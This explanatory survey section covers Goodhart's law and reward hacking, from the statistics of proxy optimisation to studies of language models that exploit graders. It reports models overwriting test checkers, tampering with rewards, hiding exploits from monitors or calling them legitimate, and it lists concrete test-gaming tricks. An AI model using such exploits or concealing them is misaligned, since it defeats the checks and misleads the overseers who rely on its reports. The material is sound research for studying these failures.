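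Suppose a network answers yes or no from 20 features, each present or absent, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. If the training data cover 10,000 of them, the network can answer the other 1,038,576 in any way without raising its training loss, so $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ different rules fit the data perfectly. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that far more rules fit a finite sample than give the best answers in the world the sample came from.

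All these rules have the same loss, so the training procedure determines which one comes out. Take a very small model that multiplies two features by adjustable weights and adds the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Consider a model that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In the training data, the intended feature $x_1$ always equals the correct answer $y$, and an accidental clue $x_2$ always equals $3y$. Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ give zero loss, including $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which give the clue no weight. But the slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to its feature, so training changes $w_2$ three times as fast as $w_1$. Starting from zero, the weights end at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, and the clue contributes nine tenths of the output. If the clue later becomes $x_2 = -3y$, the output is $0.1y - 0.9y = -0.8y$, which has the wrong sign.

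Large networks also tend to learn rules that are simple for them, which is one source of the shortcuts in image networks. Maier and colleagues mention a network that learned to associate insects with the foliage behind them. This tendency often helps a network with new examples, so it does harm only where the simple rule and the intended one give different answers.

A grader, like the training data, can fail to single out the intended solution. Wang and colleagues describe graders as compressing many qualities into one number, which gives very different outputs the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can score equally, and if fabrication takes less work, training tends to produce fabricated proofs. They offer this as a hypothesis that connects many known cases. More varied data or a more careful grader would rule out some unwanted solutions, but no finite sample rules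 out all of them.

### High scores contain lucky errors

Now suppose the score is the true value plus an error, $U = V + e$, and the designer keeps the options with the highest scores. Let $V$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed (the bell curve), both with an average of zero and the same variance. An option scores 4. Because $V$ and $e$ have the same distribution, neither is likely to account for more of the 4 than the other, so the expected true value is 2. In general,

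$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, u$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the true value and the error. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 predicts a true value of only 1.

The score is unbiased for any option the designer picks in advance, since its error is zero on average. Choosing by score creates the bias, because options whose errors inflate their scores are more likely to be chosen. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines it with Goodhart's law. On average, the designer in the example gets less than the chosen option's score but more than the zero expected from choosing at random.

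*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a system in which nine AI agents looked for better ways to train a model. Some privately ran the same method from many random starting points, called seeds, and shared only the best result. If results across seeds follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the method's true average. Akhbari calls this kind of gap an "overfitting tax". It grows with the total number of attempts a search ranks, so spreading the attempts over many rounds does not avoid it.

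### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors, stricter selection still raises the true value. This can change if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Enormous errors are then rare but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such errors can remove the whole benefit of selection. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

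$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the required score $t$ rises, the options that reach it become no better on average than options picked at random.

In an invented example, half of the options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. The table gives the average true value of the selected options under three kinds of error. The normal and exponential errors have a variance of 1. The heavy-tailed error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x \ge 1$, and its variance is only 0.75.

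| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 7% by score | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Top one in a million | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, an option needs a score above 10 to reach the top 0.1%. A good option then needs an error above 9, which has a 1 in 729 chance, and a bad one needs an error above 11, which has a 1 in 1,331 chance. Good options in the top 0.1% therefore outnumber bad ones by less than two to one. To reach the top one in a million, a good option needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101, and those chances are almost equal. With normal errors, good options in the top 0.1% outnumber bad ones by thousands to one.

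The three columns correspond roughly to three regimes of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, named two of them, based on how score and true value correlate among the top scorers. In the *weak* regime, the correlation is about zero and further selection is useless, as in the exponential column. In the *strong* regime, the correlation is negative and further selection does harm, as in the heavy-tailed column. There, the bad options that score above 10 average 15.5 and the good ones average 14.5, because the bad ones needed larger errors to score that high.

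Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a *benign* regime, in which the correlation also fades but the true value still rises to its maximum, as in the normal column. They also redefined the weak regime as one where the true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and the strong regime as one where it falls to its minimum. The heavy-tailed column is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one, because its average returns to 0 rather than falling to −1. In their example of the strong regime, large errors occur mostly where the true value is low.

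A high initial correlation gives little protection against heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The designer's measure underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Among 100,000 random settings of the program, the one that scored highest on the designer's measure had a true value of 986, while the setting with the highest true value had 56,539. The satisfaction formula gives very large rewards for near-perfect matches, which contributes to this gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

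Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard, the penalty on KL divergence that keeps a language model close to its starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's scores have the heavy tail from the table. A new policy could behave as before 99% of the time and give answers that score above 1,000 the other 1%. This raises the average score by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving answers that score above a million once in 100,000 attempts also raises the average by more than 10, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores, for any average score, some policy reaches it with almost no divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes under such a policy. The proof shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score well, so training may produce one of those instead.

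They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for extreme texts found none that would help a policy exploit the reward. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

If real reward models have light tails, the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true value. They give an example in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none. A score above 10 then requires either a true value above 10, which has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{23}$, or a mediocre option with an error about five standard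 deviations out, which is vastly more likely. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre, although the errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value. (The paper gives the limit of the average true value as 0. It should be 1, because the better of the mediocre options need slightly less luck.)

### What the score leaves out

A score that perfectly measures part of what the designer wants can still be gamed, with bad results, if it omits the rest. Suppose a worker divides 10 hours between two tasks, spending $a$ hours on one and $b$ hours on the other. The true value is $\ln a + \ln b$, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before, but the proxy is $\ln a$ alone.

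| Hours on $a$ | Hours on $b$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Moving time from $b$ to $a$ raises the true value at first, because $a$ was neglected. Past the even split, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The last step adds only 0.10 to the proxy and lowers the true value by 4.50. The loss is this large because moving a small amount of time changes the true value by $1/a - 1/b$ per hour, and $1/b$ grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

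In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this problem with any number of quantities that compete for limited resources. They first proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing quantity were above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by moving resources from it to a measured one, so the state would not be final.

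A minimum may be acceptable, so they also worked out when the loss becomes serious. Two conditions together guarantee that the true value eventually falls below any chosen level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns like those in the table typically make the first condition hold. If the true value were $a + b$ instead, it would stay at 10 however the worker divided the time. If a rule reserved one hour for $b$, the second condition would fail, and shifting time to $a$ could not bring the true value below 2.20.

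The paper's example is a site that ranks posts. Its owner values four qualities equally, but the score covers only two, and the squares of the four qualities cannot add up to more than 100. The best ranking for the owner gives each quality 5, for a total of 20. Optimising only the two measured qualities raises each of them to about 7.1 and, if none can be negative, reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

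The argument also fits the legal essays in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment. The proxy rewarded citations and legal expressions but not the answer itself, and because length was limited, the answer took up space that could have gone to rewarded content.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an older result from economics, in which Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. In their model an AI agent may also care about the designer's goal to some extent. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 says how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. If $w_i$ is the importance of quality $i$ to the designer and $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as though the weight were

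$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

They proved that every quality the evaluation misses gets at most the effort it would get under the ideal division, and strictly less under mild conditions. In the ten-hour example, with all weights equal to 1, an agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 spends 6.67 hours on the measured task and 3.33 on the unmeasured one, for a true value of 3.10, close to the ideal 3.22. With a $\lambda$ of 0.9, the split is 9.09 and 0.91 hours, and the true value falls to 2.11. An agent that partly shares the designer's goal still neglects the unmeasured task, but far less than one that follows only the score.

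Wang and Huang propose computing the ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$ before a system's release to predict which qualities will suffer. If a reward model gave too much weight to users' satisfaction and too little to accuracy, they would predict flattery from the ratios. They take a ratio above 1 as the sign that a quality will get too much effort, but this actually depends on how the quality's ratio compares with the others. In the ten-hour example, the measured task has a ratio of exactly 1 and still gets more than five hours.

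They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, 10 tools require 55 checks (10 individual uses and 45 interactions), and 100 tools require 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050.

One overall score for the finished work could cover all these interactions if each quality affected the score in the right proportion. Wang and Huang argue that a single number gives the agent information about only one dimension of quality. This argument is weak because the designer's true value is also a single number in their model, and an evaluation equal to it would cause no distortion. They concede that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Such links reduce the distortion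 but rarely remove it.

### Proxies that can never be gamed

One might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards under the two functions. If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

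"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any set of rooms the proxy ranks higher than another includes at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, leaving details out is safe only if all of them together matter no more than any single detail that remains.

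But even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room on some days and skip it on others. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, every day. Its proxy score and true value are both 1 per day. Another policy cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day, so its proxy score is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly always so. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for at least one policy the set also includes every sufficiently small change in its probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must either rank all the policies identically, or one of them must be trivial, giving every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum:

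$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions usually counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which policies improve. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some small change in behaviour increases reward under one and decreases it under the other. In an open set of policies, a small enough change of this kind stays within the set. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not prevent this.

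Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps, because the harmful small changes may not be on the list. Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts $F^{\pi}$ all lie on one straight line. Each non-trivial reward either rises or falls steadily along that line, so any two rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

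The 2026 paper also considers simulators, like the one that recorded no stress on the aircraft in Feldt's landing experiment. A simulator is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. If the set of policies is rich enough, such reversals are again almost unavoidable. Restricting the set to a finite list of policies helps less than it does for rewards, because for some lists no imperfect simulator is both unexploitable and informative.

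The theorem helps explain why patching a reward so often leaves a loophole. In the invented version of the boat race, a bonus for finishing made the lap the better choice in a short run but not in a longer one, so it moved the reversal without removing it. Yet the theorem is a worst-case result and does not predict how a trained system will behave. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach it. For example, the best policies under the two-room proxy clean both counted rooms every day and have a true value of at least 2, more than either policy in the reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower one, in which hacking occurs only if the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than an ordinary starting policy.

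### Exploits that weaker systems miss

A flaw in a score does no harm until some system finds it. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the policies a search might try is an exploit with a top score and no true value, and the rest are honest policies worth about 5. The chance that a search of $n$ random attempts finds an exploit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

The chance that the search finds an exploit is 1% for 100 attempts, 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. The search keeps any exploit it finds, so the expected true value drops from 4.95 to 1.84 and then to almost nothing. A designer who had tested only the 100-attempt search would have had good reason to trust the score.

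Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such changes in trained agents by writing flawed rewards for several simulated settings and varying the agents' capability, for example by using larger networks. Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred in 5 of the 9 settings. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed past a threshold.

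In one of these settings, a car had to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car join, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nine cars are on the motorway, and all ten travel at 25 metres per second if the tenth joins. If the tenth stays stopped on the slip road, the other nine travel at 30 and the average rises to 27. Those nine cover 3 kilometres in 100 seconds instead of 120, but the tenth never completes its journey.

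Better optimisation can also change behaviour abruptly even when the designer's idea of the task is sound. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that began to turn cartwheels, improving its performance so much that it broke the simulator.

Wang and colleagues expect exploits to escalate as models become more capable, from exaggerating surface features such as length, to shortcuts like fabricated reasoning, to manipulating the grader and finally the tests or tools around it. Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a threshold above which an agent starts to put effort into weakening its evaluation, but they have not proved this in general. For example, if $a$ hours of work on a task are worth $\ln a$ to the agent, an extra hour adds about $1/a$. If an hour of tampering is worth 0.1, tampering becomes worthwhile once the agent has spent 10 hours on the task.

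The evidence is mixed on whether more capable language models exploit proxies more. When Rajan asked two Claude models for patches that passed the tests without solving the issue, the stronger one succeeded on many more tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute found no consistent link between capability and how often models cheated, and Gao and colleagues found that using a larger language model did not make overoptimisation worse in their experiment. Capability determines which exploits a model can find, but whether it uses them also depends on its training and instructions.

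### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four kinds.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Reporting the best of 20 training runs |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme scores | Spending 9.99 of 10 hours on the measured task |
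| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal, because the measure does not cause it | Blocking the cleaning robot's camera |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Faking records to satisfy a grader |

The normal-error argument describes the regressional kind. Heavy-tailed errors fall between the regressional and extremal kinds, because selection works the same way as with normal errors but fails only at very high scores. The argument about omitted quantities is mainly extremal, because a small shift away from the even split does little harm but a large one is ruinous.

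Shortcuts such as relying on the foliage behind an insect are partly a causal failure, because adding leaves to a photograph does not put an insect in it. They can also fail because new pictures differ from old ones. Greater capability makes both extremal and adversarial failures easier to reach. The adversarial category is hard to apply to a trained network with no evident aims. For example, CycleGAN's training worked like an attack on one of its own networks, although there was no attacker. Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not belong in the table because it concerns whether a reversal exists, not what causes it.

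### Worst cases and typical behaviour

Maier and colleagues conclude from this theory that a designer who cannot write down the true goal also cannot measure how the proxy's errors are distributed, and so cannot know in advance when optimisation will start to do harm. They argue that the strong regime is therefore a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need to limit optimisation.

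But not knowing which regime applies is no evidence for the worst one, and several of the theorems describe worst cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that optimising a measure can drive the true value to minus infinity, even if the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every true value. Their proof uses a constructed case in which the worst options have the heaviest error tails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee covers any optimisation method, but it describes what eventually happens without specifying when. Kwa and colleagues' result on KL divergence and the theorem on unhackable rewards both show that bad policies exist, without giving the probability that training finds one.

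The formulas for normal errors and for divided effort predict average outcomes only if the error variance or $\lambda$ is known. In practice, someone has to estimate them by checking the true value of at least some outputs, because quality and error can produce the same high score.

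## How reinforcement learning strengthens an exploit and how far it spreads

A flawed score makes bad policies possible, but training produces one only if it rewards attempts that lead to such a policy. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses *policy-gradient* methods, which compare attempts and adjust the network to favour those that score higher.

### How one attempt changes the policy

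The software gives each trajectory an *advantage*, $A$, which is its reward minus the average reward of comparable attempts. It then changes each parameter $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \, A \sum_t \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the sum runs over the actions in the trajectory. For a language model, each action is a token. Training makes these actions more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Every action in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed attempt becomes less likely too.

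In *Maco-RL*, the model attempts each task eight times, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. The table shows the resulting advantages if exploits and honest successes earn 1 and failures earn 0.

| Eight attempts at one task | Exploit | Honest success | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest failures | – | – | 0 |
| 1 exploit, 7 honest failures | 1 | – | −0.14 |
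| 1 exploit, 4 honest successes, 3 honest failures | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| 1 exploit, 7 honest successes | 0 | 0 | – |

If every attempt at a task fails, the agent learns nothing from it. When the agent cannot solve a task honestly, an exploit is therefore the only behaviour that training can strengthen. If some attempts succeed honestly, training strengthens those too and strengthens the exploit less. If all the other attempts succeed, training does not strengthen the exploit at all.

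A simple model shows how a rare exploit can take over. Suppose one parameter $z$ sets the probability $p$ of using the exploit, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The exploit always earns 1, and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. The average reward is $J = p + (1-p)s$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(1-s)$$

While $p$ is small, the agent rarely tries the exploit, so $p$ grows slowly. If $\eta = 1$ and honest attempts never succeed, $p$ takes about 95 updates to rise from 1% to 10%, but only about 27 more to reach 90%. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, both stages take ten times as long. A real network has far more parameters, so these numbers illustrate only the shape of the curve.

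In *Steering RL Training*, the small language model Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems and could overwrite the function that checked its answers. Without being prompted to, it learned this exploit in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and then used it in 79% of test attempts.

### Exploits among rewarded attempts

An early Maco-RL training run included CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent had to add features to existing software and earned a reward only if all the required tests passed. Some agents copied the finished code from leftover files instead of writing it. These exploits made up 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories but 42.84% of the rewarded ones.

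If every exploit earned a reward, the share of all trajectories that earned one was

$$\frac{0.1233}{0.4284} \approx 0.288$$

Honest successes then made up $0.288 - 0.123 = 0.165$ of all trajectories. Honest attempts made up 0.877, so about 19% of them succeeded, and an exploit was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as an honest attempt. If only half of the exploits earned a reward, the honest success rate would be about 9%, but the ratio would still be 5.3.

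The ratio gives only a rough idea of how strongly training favoured the exploit, because it is an average over many tasks, whereas each update compares attempts at a single task. The totals also do not show whether exploits became more common during the run. But many of the tasks were hard enough that an exploit could be the only successful attempt. The developers had a related model try each of 3,122 CodeWorld tasks eight times, and it never succeeded on 2,566 of them.

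Choosing tasks efficiently can also reinforce an exploit. Maco-RL favours tasks that the agent has recently solved in about a quarter of its attempts, to turn occasional successes into reliable skills. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets about 80 times the weight of one solved in all eight. If an exploit produced that one success, this rule would repeatedly return the agent to the task where the exploit worked.

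A lenient grader can similarly reinforce simple errors. Maco-RL also trained its agent on office tasks, where an AI judge helped set the reward. At step 93, one attempt got full marks although the software had rejected 90 of its commands as malformed. By step 95, every office-task trajectory used for training contained rejected commands. The developers attribute this to the grading. Deducting 0.1 per error did not prevent further training collapses. Training became stable after they also shortened the attempts and gave zero reward at the first malformed command.

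### When a penalty deters a violation

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) tries to explain how a model that seemed to understand its safety instructions could still attack Hugging Face. The paper considers agents that earn reward for completing tasks and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $h$ and a violation with probability $v$. Success earns $R$, and the monitor catches a violation with probability $d$ and deducts $P$. Breaking the rule then has the higher expected reward if

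$$vR - dP > hR, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d < \frac{(v-h)R}{P}$$

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $h = 0.1$, a violation succeeds with probability $v = 0.9$, success earns a reward of $R = 1$, and being caught carries a penalty of $P = 2$. With these invented values, a violation has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt until the monitor catches 40% of violations. If a caught agent also loses its reward for success, the threshold falls to about 28%. The threshold also depends on the difficulty of the task. If a caught agent keeps its reward, the threshold is 5% when honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and 45% when the task is impossible.

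*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had earlier applied the same logic from law and economics, in which agents weigh the gains from misconduct against the risk of being caught. Baum argues that these incentives also affect how an agent interprets a rule. A rule is evidence of what its designers want, but an agent that gets more reward by breaking it may learn to treat it as an obstacle. Training can likewise favour *motivated reasoning*, in which the agent constructs a justification for a rewarded violation. This can happen even if no grader scores the reasoning, because in a policy-gradient method the reasoning tokens share the advantage of the actions they lead to.

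More training can make the problem worse by teaching the agent to avoid the monitor. In the example, a violation is worth −0.1 if the monitor catches half of them, less than the 0.1 for honesty. If the agent learns to hide well enough that the monitor catches only 30%, a violation is worth 0.3. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not help if the agent can distinguish it from task training, because the agent can learn to obey the rules only during alignment training.

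### Does training maximise expected reward?

The calculation assumes that training ends with the policy that has the highest expected reward. But policy-gradient training starts from an existing model and updates it using only the model's own attempts, so it cannot strengthen an exploit that the model never tries, however high the reward would be.

The training formula can also weaken the effect of a penalty. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 and an eighth receives a penalty. The eighth has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 2 or 16, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to that attempt's distance from the group's mean reward. *TAP* (2026) tested this with agents that could check for danger before acting. Most risky episodes still ended in a violation when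 the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, and the agents rarely checked first. Maco-RL does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a penalty still affects training.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested a similar payoff calculation, which uses a model's success rate before training to predict when training will teach it to bluff. On one set of logic problems, five of six runs at payoffs just below the predicted threshold still ended honest. Such runs first became less honest, then recovered as the model got better at the task. Payoffs evidently matter, but a calculation can give the wrong answer if it assumes that the honest success rate stays fixed during training.

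Selection can favour a mix of actions over a single best one. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models many copies of an agent that all face the same situation. If the situation rewards a forbidden action 80% of the time and compliance otherwise, and only the rewarded copies survive, the population grows fastest when 80% of its copies take the forbidden action. A policy that maximised expected reward would always take it. The model describes competing copies, so it is only indirect evidence about training one network.

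*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave fully trained models small coding tasks in which they could cheat. One sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model, while a threat of review deterred only one model. Models that only weighed the gain against the risk of detection should have responded more to the threat than to the rule. But the experiment changed only the instructions and did not train the models to profit from breaking the rule.

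These results make the calculation less reliable as a forecast, but it still shows which way the reward pushes the model. It also fits the rise in probing during the training that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, although OpenAI has not isolated the cause.

### From exploiting tests to other misbehaviour

An exploit can spread to tasks where training never rewarded it. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that a model trained while it could see its own score or balance pursued that number in new domains at the expense of the task. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with relatively harmless opportunities for gaming, and the model later tampered with its own reward. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted this in 100,000 trials. Mild gaming may therefore lead to the first attempts at more serious gaming, which training can then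 strengthen.

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Anthropic reported it in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The models learned how to fool coding tests, either from their instructions or from artificial documents added to their training. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then led them to use these exploits. The wider misbehaviour included misaligned reasoning followed by a safe-looking final answer, so checking only the answers would have missed the misalignment.

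A separate experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found that misalignment scores rose when a model began to exploit its reward, but not in runs where the model never learned to do so. The researchers then used *inoculation prompts* to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to exploit the reward, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never had. This may be because a model with permission to exploit the reward is no longer being rewarded for disobeying.

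The researchers also tried to teach the same idea through artificial documents. The resulting model's answers described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and often kept to this position in debate and under hostile questioning. The model still developed emergent misalignment. The text in its context during an attempt seems to matter more than the beliefs expressed in its answers.

Low misalignment scores do not prove that the problem is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in contexts that trigger it. Reward hacking does not always lead to emergent misalignment, however. The two models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained with reinforcement learning alone hacked their graders without becoming egregiously misaligned.

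In some experiments, hacking was hard to produce. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning elicited less hacking than expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily after supervised training. Qwen3-4B reliably learned its exploit in *Steering RL Training*, but a single trick worked on every problem there, so the model had less need to generalise.

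*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks.

### Permission and prohibition during training

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built on Anthropic's design to test how instructions affect the hacking itself. They trained four small open models on difficult programming problems and told them about three exploits:

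- The program can end the test early and report success.
- It can return an object that counts as equal to any answer.
- It can add a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

A separate strict test, which these tricks could not fool, checked the programs but did not affect the reward. The researchers tried five versions of one part of the instructions, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. Under all five, the pass rate on the ordinary tests rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Forbidding the exploits delayed them and made them somewhat less common but did not stop them.

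The instructions often had a larger effect on what the models wrote about their exploits. The table shows the percentage of confirmed hacks in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the model's reasoning openly described the exploit.

| Instruction during training | Larger Qwen | Smaller Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Only passing matters | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
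| No comment | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Do not hack | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

Some models hid their exploits, and others presented them as legitimate. The smaller Qwen model could still identify the exploits as cheating when asked about them in general, but when asked about its own use of them, it often claimed that they prevented cheating.

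These prohibitions failed, although one sentence had worked in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. The difference is probably that Hu and colleagues kept training the models, and each rewarded hack made them more likely to ignore the instruction. The models also almost never solved the problems honestly, so training had little else to strengthen. A prohibition might work better on tasks the model can do.

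### Exploits that pass between agents

An agent can also pick up an exploit from another agent's work without any change to its parameters. To study this, Hu and colleagues taught models about exploits through artificial documents that described the exploits as misaligned. Reinforcement learning then led the models to hack even though their instructions didn't mention hacking. The researchers showed solutions from two of these models to 14 other models, which had to solve different problems.

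The table gives results for eight of the 14 models when the source was a Qwen model that mostly used the settings-file trick. The first column shows how often a model hacked on its first attempt after seeing ten of the source's passing solutions. The second shows how often, when the first attempt failed, the model hacked at least once while revising its work. In the third, the model worked alongside the source for 12 rounds and could read a shared record of their past solutions and results.

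| Model | First attempt, % | After failing, % | Shared record, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 36.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 59.9 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 |

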